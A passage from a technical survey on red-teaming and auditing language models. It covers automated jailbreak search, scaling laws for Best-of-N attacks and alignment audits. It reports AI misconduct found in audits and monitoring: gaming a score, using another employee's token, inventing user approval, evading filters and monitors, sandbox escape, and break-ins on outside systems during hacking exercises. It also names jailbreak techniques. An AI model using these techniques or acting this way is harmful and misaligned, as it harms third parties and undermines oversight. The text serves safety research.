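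Jain and colleagues provide further evidence against relying on old attacks. They saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original target, but in only 12% on the other two models. The direction of transfer mattered a lot. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Replaying a fixed list is still an easy way to check whether known attacks have started working again after an update.

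### Searching over attack programs

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen defences they studied that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They split known attacks into reusable pieces, such as algorithms, loss functions and ways of simplifying the network, and had a program search for good combinations. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best existing tool on 10 of 24 image defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. People still had to invent any new pieces.

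AI coding agents can search a much larger space, because they can rewrite the attack program itself. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave Claude Code a single Python file that contained a complete procedure for generating jailbreaks. In each cycle, the agent studies the previous results, forms a hypothesis about why some attacks worked, and edits the file. A separate program, which the agent may not change, runs the new version for five minutes. Three language models from different companies judge the target's answers by majority vote, and the attack program receives a score:

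S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered)

The agent keeps the edit if S rises and otherwise restores the old version. Either way, it records what it learned in a notes file. The four smaller terms discourage the agent from repeating one trick.

To test whether writing code helped, Gautam and colleagues ran 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules. In the later cycles, attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything in the file. The unrestricted agent wrote procedures that combined several techniques and chose between them based on the type of request. The experiment covered only one target, so the advantage might be larger or smaller on others.

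Against two harder targets, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the initial techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then switched to two other techniques, which together account for 97% of the successful attacks in that run. The first teaches the target a cipher and puts the request in code, and the second places the request after a long series of harmless examples. The agent's instructions included hints about attacking advanced models, so it is unclear how much of this it invented.

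The two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours, with text-only access and no model training. Gautam and colleagues distilled the results into two lists of 200 prompts, which succeeded 40.0% and 35.7% of the time on five models that the agent had not attacked. The best of eight existing collections reached 23.0%. The comparison somewhat favors AutoRISE, because several of the collections consist of plain harmful requests with no added attack technique. The finished lists are also static attacks. When Gautam and colleagues reran prompts on the two harder targets, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

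*Claudini* (2026) applies the same idea to gradient attacks. Given more than 30 published algorithms and a fixed computing budget, its agents wrote new algorithms. The best one was tested against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens text for safety, using requests about weapons of mass destruction the agent had not seen. It succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. Another algorithm, which an agent developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, while the best older method succeeded 82% of the time. The attack only had to make MetaSecAlign output a single word, which is probably easier than making it carry out a harmful action.

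The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and they did far worse without the library. When one agent could find no more real improvements, it gamed the test by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying random seeds until some scored well. Its training score improved a lot, but its results on new requests did not.

These results largely undermine the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tramèr and colleagues themselves needed only known tools to break thirteen defences, and the agents were good at recombining known tools. People still had to supply the library, a sound score and the rules against cheating. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence. AutoRISE is cheap enough that few developers could object to the cost, although the gradient version of the search also needs the model's weights and much more computing power.

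### Choosing a method and reading an empty result

For the file assistant, a static list is a sensible start because it costs almost nothing. The developer could then run a refining or evolutionary attacker several times, with two or three different models writing the attacks. If these find nothing, it's worth paying people to try. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them exactly how the defence works. Gradient attacks are most useful against image inputs and against classifiers whose weights the developer has. Training an attacker makes sense for a company that will use it on many versions of a product. A coding agent is a cheap way to try procedures nobody on the team has thought of.

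If every attack fails, the assistant may be robust or the search may be weak. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs for image attacks, each of which should not occur if the search is working:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
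- A much larger ε does not produce more successes.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.

The adversarially trained classifier in the digit tutorial passed the checks that were tried. It got 2.8% of pictures wrong under the 20-step attack. Doubling the number of steps raised the error rate only to 2.9%, starting from random points left it at 2.8%, and a single-step attack caused slightly fewer errors, at 2.6%.

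Similar checks work for language models. The developer can run the same attack on a copy of the assistant with its defences removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended version is not evidence that the defence works. Letting the attacker edit the user's own instructions should make deletions easy, so if they remain rare, something is wrong with the attacker or its score. The transcripts may show the cause, such as an attacker model that refused to write any attacks. The developer can also check whether successes were still becoming more common when the budget ran out, as they were after 15 rounds in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues.

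## Auditing for misaligned behaviour and what audits have caught

In every search described so far, an attacker was trying to make the system fail. But even without an attacker, the file assistant could delete a colleague's folder because it was keeping the assistant from finishing a job, then tell the user that everything went smoothly. Developers look for this kind of behaviour with alignment audits, in which people or other models put the target model in many situations and watch what it does.

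The goal is still to find the x that maximises harm(f(x)), but x is now a whole situation, with instructions, files, tools and other people's replies, that may span hundreds of actions. Ordering the target to misbehave would test only whether it obeys bad orders, which audits usually score separately. To learn what the target does on its own initiative, the auditor has to create an opportunity to misbehave and let the target choose whether to take it. Scoring is also harder, because someone has to read the transcript to decide whether the model knew it was overstepping or tried to hide it.

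### How an automated audit works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. A Petri audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. A seed for the file assistant might describe a user who urgently needs to free 50 gigabytes on a disk where the only thing that large is a colleague's research data.

An auditor model writes a system prompt based on the seed, then plays the user and simulates the tools. When the target lists the files on the disk, the auditor invents the listing. If the target stops to ask for permission, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a more impatient user or a vaguer folder name, so one audit can contain many branches. A judge model then scores the transcript on a fixed list of behaviours, such as deceiving the user or taking drastic steps nobody requested. Researchers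 read some transcripts to check that the scores make sense.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) supplied 181 seeds. Two auditor models from different companies each ran every seed once, and three judges scored every transcript, so each target had 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It tended to act on its own initiative and then misdescribe what it had done when the user asked.

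Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets users change the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic also connected it to Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri covers many behaviours in less depth.

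Anthropic's internal version is larger, with about 1,450 seeds, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model but with more safeguards on Fable 5. Two investigator models, Mythos 5 itself and a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse, each worked from every seed, for about 2,900 sessions per target. Some sessions gave the target a real computer in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and 86 seeds began from real internal work that offered a good chance to undermine the company's safety efforts. The judge was another Claude model, so its errors may overlap with those of the models it judged.

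The judge scored every session on every behaviour that could apply, even when the topic made that behaviour unlikely. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of seeds and do not estimate how often a model will misbehave in use. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addresses that question more directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train investigator agents, language models that write natural-sounding prompts to bring out a stated behaviour. Let b(x) be the chance that the target shows the behaviour on prompt x, p(x) the chance of x under a model of natural prompts, and q(x) the chance that the investigator writes x. Then

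log P(behaviour under natural prompts) ≥ average over q of [log b(x) + log p(x) − log q(x)].

The last two terms penalise prompts that the investigator writes far more often than ordinary users would. Suppose one natural prompt in 100,000 is a hurried request to clear a shared disk, and the assistant deletes the wrong folder half the time it gets such a request. An investigator that writes only these prompts, in their natural proportions, can show that the assistant deletes the wrong folder on at least 1 in 200,000 natural prompts. The true rate could be much higher, because other prompts may cause the same behaviour. The result also depends on how well p describes what people actually write.

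### What audits found in 2026

On the internal audit, Mythos 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. In one session, it had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It came across another employee's access token and used it, even though it had called doing so "ethically questionable" in its reasoning.

Another test in the June card closely resembles the file assistant. Anthropic collected real internal sessions in which Claude models had deleted files, altered live databases or done similar damage without proper permission. It cut each session off just before the damage and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects. The judge flagged only 1% to 2% of sessions, even though all of them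 started from points where a model had gone wrong.

Andon Labs, an outside tester, had models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and told them that only the most profitable would keep operating. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but then was the only one of three models to start doing it. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research. It never did so unprompted. When the testers gave it a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AISI notes that a model may never encounter such a transcript in real use, but that small missteps could lead it into a similar position.

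Later models scored better. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on the internal audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, published in September, places them slightly behind Opus 5 and ahead of Mythos 5. During that round of testing, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

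### What monitoring found

Anthropic also monitors most of its internal use of new models, including test runs. For Mythos 5, this monitoring found several kinds of misconduct, each in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The model renamed a command to get past a filter on it. It also invented a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change.

In one strange case, a setup error started several agents in the same folder to solve mathematics problems. The agents killed one another's processes, disguised the names of their own and launched decoys.

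Monitoring can find such cases because it covers so much activity. A random sample of 2,900 completions would have at most about a one in four chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Auditors compensate by choosing situations where misconduct is more likely, but they have to think of those situations first.

### The break-ins

The most serious misconduct of the year occurred in tests meant to measure hacking skill. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis.

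All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database. | A simulation |
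| Internal research model | Tried to enter several outside systems and got into one. It stopped after realising that they were real. | At first, a replica of the whole internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command didn't work. It then broke into an outside machine and read someone's personal information. | Part of the exercise |

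In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had generally said they were attacking practice targets. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Much of the evidence for biased reasoning concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its actions.

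Anthropic then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and had the model continue from that point many times. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned its original route every time only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

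A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A short audit test soon after the instructions could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be hours into a job.

Opus 4.7 already said that the company was real, and further proof made no difference, but prohibiting access did. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited continuations, in 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in none when the user's instructions prohibited it. An audit that varied only how real the target looked would not have revealed this effect.

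### Whether earlier audits had shown the tendency

The June card had already reported milder misalignment in Mythos 5, which sometimes acted recklessly to finish a task, probed the limits of its sandbox and knew it was overstepping. Andon Labs had also observed it excusing misconduct on the grounds that its customers were only simulated. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", and it now says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

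One reason is that Anthropic had never audited a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. Test length may also have mattered. Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package after more than 60 actions and published it after about 1,400, whereas the June test of destructive behaviour stopped after eight actions. Anthropic had chosen that limit because fewer than 2% of trial runs first became destructive after that point, but the trial runs began at points where the model was already close to causing damage.

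Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. In audits, the version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment. Anthropic discounted the difference because it was within the normal variation between training runs, and released that version, which employees found much more usable. It now believes that dropping the training was a mistake.

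Anthropic already had the evidence in its records, because the break-ins occurred in tests that it routinely runs before a release. It found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only after discovering in August that the search had missed some transcripts. A broader scan covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. The scan found nothing else as serious.

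A model's reasoning can mislead even a careful reader of its transcripts, and it could mislead a judge in an audit. When Anthropic ran its existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic has since added several scenarios based on the incidents. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a second set of tasks, which no model could finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. A good result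 in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, even when both test for the same kind of recklessness.

A third scenario imitated an incident at OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack. Anthropic had also deliberately trained an experimental model on tasks that encourage cheating. That model repeated the attack in 38% of runs, which at least shows that the scenario could detect the behaviour.

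AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model took unauthorised actions there too, so the configuration error cannot explain all of its conduct. The September system card raised Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the incidents. Anthropic has given the evaluation group METR wide access to investigate the incidents independently.

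### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being audited. In one scenario, a patient's prescription was about to go out at ten times the normal dose. Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. Such evaluation awareness could hide misconduct that would occur in real use.

The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. For the June card, Anthropic also used three other methods:

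- It asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a test.
- It used probes, which measure how closely the model's internal activations match a pattern associated with being tested or observed.
- It used a second model to translate activations into written descriptions, and counted those that mentioned a test. These descriptions can be wrong.

The methods agreed only weakly. Audits that started from real coding sessions scored like ordinary work on the probes, but the other two methods still detected more awareness in them than in real use. All the measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, such as one in which a previous copy of the model had left instructions for escaping the sandbox.

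AISI's results show why counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to tell whether it can recognise a test. After AISI made its scenarios more realistic, Mythos 5 never mentioned a test when it started from scratch, and did so 1.3% of the time when it appeared to have already begun the sabotage. But when the testers showed it pairs of real and imitation transcripts and asked which was which, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview and 50% for guessing.

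To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened three related patterns in the model's activations during 200 audits. Weakening one of them made Mythos 5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The other two had smaller, less consistent effects. The evidence is modest, because weakening some irrelevant patterns for comparison changed misconduct by a similar amount. Anthropic concluded that awareness was probably not hiding extreme misconduct in the kinds of situation it had tested.

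During the break-ins, Mythos 5 behaved badly while saying that it was in a simulation. In the later imitation of that incident, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in every run with severe harm. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may also incline models to assume they are in a simulation when unsure.

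### What more realistic audits achieve

Auditors can remove some signs of a test more easily than others. Petri 2.0 distinguishes environment-driven cues, such as a user who talks like a language model, from task-driven cues, such as an AI assistant suddenly gaining access to scandalous company secrets. It reduced the first kind by rewriting seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together cut mentions of testing by a median of 47.3%.

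Most measures of misconduct stayed about the same, but several models acted less on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some targets had overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious. A fall in misconduct after such changes may therefore mean only that the audit has become a weaker search.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. An audit's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one, so 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

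Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether a model would cheat on an impossible programming task. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of such tasks, but the judge could still identify most of the tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

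Better materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In an audit where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Dish, an addition to Petri 3.0, goes further by running the target inside the software that surrounds it in a product. According to Meridian Labs, the target then receives its real system prompt and tools, while the auditor acts as the user. For the file assistant, the auditor would have to invent much less, though a simulated disk could still contain suspiciously convenient files.

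### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics object that these audits show little about how models behave in real use. They argue that an auditor that can rewind, invent evidence and set impossible tasks will eventually provoke alarming behaviour from almost any model, and that a "harmful" action harms nobody if the model has correctly worked out that the scenario isn't real. Anthropic accepts part of this. It says that the 82%, 31% and 33% are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, and that it does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

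The break-ins are a strong reply to the objection that audits are contrived, because the real events were as contrived as many audits. If an auditor had proposed a hacking exercise that claimed to be offline, was secretly connected to the internet and shared a name with a real company, a critic could easily have called it far-fetched. Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was not. A model that behaves well only when it believes a situation is real is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell real situations from simulated ones.

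That reply supports using contrived scenarios to discover what a model may do and to compare models, but not to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work. If real emergencies also look like tests to the model, its behaviour in an audit it finds suspicious may represent its behaviour in a real emergency fairly well; otherwise, the audit may mislead. Anthropic says it cannot yet tell which is the case, because it has no good collection of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

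For less extreme failures, auditors can avoid much of the dispute by starting from real sessions, as Anthropic did with its cases of destructive behaviour. The developer of the file assistant could take jobs in which earlier versions lost someone's files, stop each one just before the loss and see what the new version does from there. This would realistically test for mistakes the developer already knows about, but it would not cover new kinds of mistake.

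## Measuring robustness by the attacker's effort

AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they have tested. The systems differ in how long they take to break, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. That difference matters a great deal if the likely attacker has little time or patience.

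A success rate for a fixed number of attempts also hides this kind of difference. An attack that has reached 5% of its goals after 15 attempts might reach 6% of them after 1,000 attempts, or 60%. Attempts also differ in how much computation they use. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that the computation behind different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, and propose measuring the attacker's total computation instead.

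The best unit of effort depends on what the attacker is short of. A stranger who attacks the file assistant through the developer's paid service has to pay for every query and may lose the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights mainly needs computing power. If a person has to invent the attack, skilled time is scarce. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, counted minutes of human work per failure in an experiment described in a later section.

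### From one attempt to many

Suppose the developer lists 200 attack goals, such as "delete the tax folder", and the attacker makes independent random attempts at each. If one attempt at goal i succeeds with probability p_i, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^N. The share of goals reached within N attempts is therefore, on average,

ASR@N = average over goals of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

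If every goal has the same probability p of being broken on each attempt, the share still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. With p = 1/11, it halves about every seven attempts.

Some goals are much harder than others, though. A convenient way to describe the spread is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying that density by (1 − p)^N simply replaces b with b + N, so the average has an exact formula:

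unbroken share = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a+b+N)] ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a) for large N.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor always divides the unbroken share by a fixed factor.

With a = 0.5 and b = 5, the mean is again 1/11 and the unbroken share is roughly 2.18/√N. The unbroken shares in the two cases start out the same but soon differ.

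| Attempts per goal | Success if goals vary, Beta(0.5, 5) | Success if every p is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 43% | 61% |
| 100 | 79% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 93% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 98% | practically 100% |

When goals vary in difficulty, the attacker achieves the easy ones early and is left with the hard ones. About 43 of the 200 goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts, and about 4 after 10,000. A developer who made only one attempt per goal could not tell which of the two columns applied.

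For such a distribution, the median number of attempts, or the whole curve, is more useful to report than the average. Attacks succeed on half the goals within 15 attempts and on 90% within about 470, but the average number of attempts needed is infinite whenever a is 1 or less, because too many goals have a p_i close to zero.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real jailbreak data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For any one request, the chance that all attempts failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over requests followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears only if the density of the p_i near zero behaves like p^(a−1). The hardest requests therefore determine how well an attack does at large budgets, which its success on easy requests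 does little to predict.

### Best-of-N and the first forecasts

Much of that data came from Best-of-N. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and altered characters in each of 159 harmful requests until the target gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. They hand-checked the answers that their automated judge flagged.

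Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With up to 100 variations per request, the rate was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%. Running 100 variations against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

Part of this is luck, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. But the variations also helped. After 500 attempts per request against GPT-4o, Best-of-N had drawn harmful answers to 56% of the requests, 22 times as many as repeating the plain wording did.

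These models are long out of date, and the lasting contribution was the forecast of success rates at larger N. Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR) fell roughly as a power of N. When the success rate is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is almost the same law as the one derived above. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

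### Predicting large attacks from small ones

A forecast from a small sample has to account for goals at which every attempt failed. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the obvious estimate of its p_i is zero, which implies that no further attempt will ever succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this with a method called SABER. They count the successes in n attempts at each goal and find the Beta distribution that makes the whole set of counts most likely. Goals with no successes then count as evidence that some goals are hard, without implying that any is impossible. The forecast starts from the measured rate and follows the power law:

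predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

In the worked example, the developer would measure an unbroken share of 21.3% after 100 attempts. The predicted broken share after 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.213 × (0.01)^0.5, or 97.9%, and the exact figure is 97.8%. The developer would have to estimate *a* from the data, which adds some error.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, random text variations reached a success rate of 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER had predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

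The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random variations on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. The random variations overtook it by the 15th attempt and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000. A developer who compared the two on single attempts would have misjudged which attack is stronger for a persistent attacker.

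The formula can also be used to predict how many attempts a target success rate requires. Using 200 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach a 95% success rate, and it needed 484. A small *a* means the attacker progresses slowly, although the paper states the opposite at one point.

All these forecasts are for independent attempts. An attacker that learns from its failures changes its p_i over time, as the attackers with memory did in the control experiment by Jain and colleagues. A curve fitted to random variations could badly underestimate such an attacker.

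### Does the power law last?

Two other studies from 2026 disagree about what happens to the curve at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that also carried optimised attack text, such as a GCG suffix. Repeated sampling of the plain requests gave a power law. With the attack text added, the unbroken share for weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell much faster, roughly as

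C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The constant μ is above zero when each attempt has at least some minimum chance of success on every goal. For example, if every p_i is at least 1%, then at most 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, of goals can remain unachieved after 1,000 attempts. If some goals have a p_i arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even with the attack text. Whether an attack produces the exponential therefore depends on its strength relative to the target's safety training.

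*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that an exponential can also come from testing too few requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, which dominates the average once the attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all the others. The chance that this one request resists every attempt falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the calculation on larger subsets of the same 400 requests, the exponential set in later, as this explanation predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues had given a similar explanation for an earlier exception, in which Best-of-N broke Llama 3 8B on every request within its budget. They argued that no very hard requests were left to produce a power law.

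Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In these experiments the exponent rose steadily, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of p_i roughly follows a bell curve across goals. This puts fewer goals extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker's progress keeps accelerating slowly. The model was fitted to at most 100 variations per request on two small Qwen models. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

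The two explanations of the exponential are compatible, because one set of goals may run out of hard cases while another has a true minimum p_i. A developer can try to tell them apart by adding more goals and checking whether the exponential moves to larger N. Biroli mostly attacked by adding random noise to the models' inputs, and the theory does not cover attacks that optimise step by step. Biroli's work therefore doesn't refute what Halder and colleagues found with GCG suffixes.

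The evidence for Biroli's model comes from AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main judge was poor: in an audit of one model's outputs, people found only 14% of the answers it had flagged harmful. The forecasts worked about as well with a stricter judge, but the estimated difficulty of the goals changed. For now, extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 seems reasonable for simple repeated attacks on similar goals, but a forecast for a million attempts would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

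### Comparing attacks by computation

Counting attempts is useful for comparing attacks of the same kind but less useful for comparing different kinds. GCG typically makes thousands of times as many queries as Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary attacker, but the evolutionary attacker also has to run a large language model to write each batch of prompts, and its queries may be longer.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack: gradient-style optimisation, a model that refines its own prompts, random sampling and a genetic algorithm. It measures the effort of each in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and fits a curve for each in which success rises quickly at first and then levels off.

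Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to get the most success per unit of computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both types of attack from the same prompt and compared their next steps, and the rewriting attacks made more progress. They also found misinformation easier to obtain than other harmful content. A developer who used only GCG, or whose test goals were mostly requests for weapons, could therefore overestimate how much computation an attack needs.

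Computation still measures only part of the attacker's effort. An attacker who uses a commercial model pays the provider's rates, and a provider that bans suspicious accounts can make each attempt more expensive without changing any p_i. This protects against outsiders, but not against anyone who has the weights.

### Whether more computation favours attack or defence

Developers can use computation too, by training a model on the attacks they find. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when attackers and developers both use more computation. They mostly used classifiers, because it is clear when an attack has changed a classifier's answer. Their models, from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks included recognising spam and judging whether a film review was positive.

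Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another about one-fiftieth its size.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or partly optimised attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more computation.

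To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. Suppose the attacker's requirement A grows with the defender's computation D as

A ∝ D^s.

If the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must also double its own to maintain the same success rate when s is 1, but needs only 41% more when s is 0.5. For every model size studied, s was below 1, so the attack success rate rises when both sides double their computation. The defender fared even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

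However, at a given level of adversarial training, measured as a share of pretraining computation, larger models took relatively more computation to attack. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and the largest models in the comparison are tiny by current standards.

The slope also doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. The defender's figure covers training, which happens once, whereas the attacker's covers a single input. A spammer would have to repeat the attack for every message unless they found a reusable suffix. The experiments left out filters and other defences that companies add around a model, as well as ways of generating attacks for training that use less compute.

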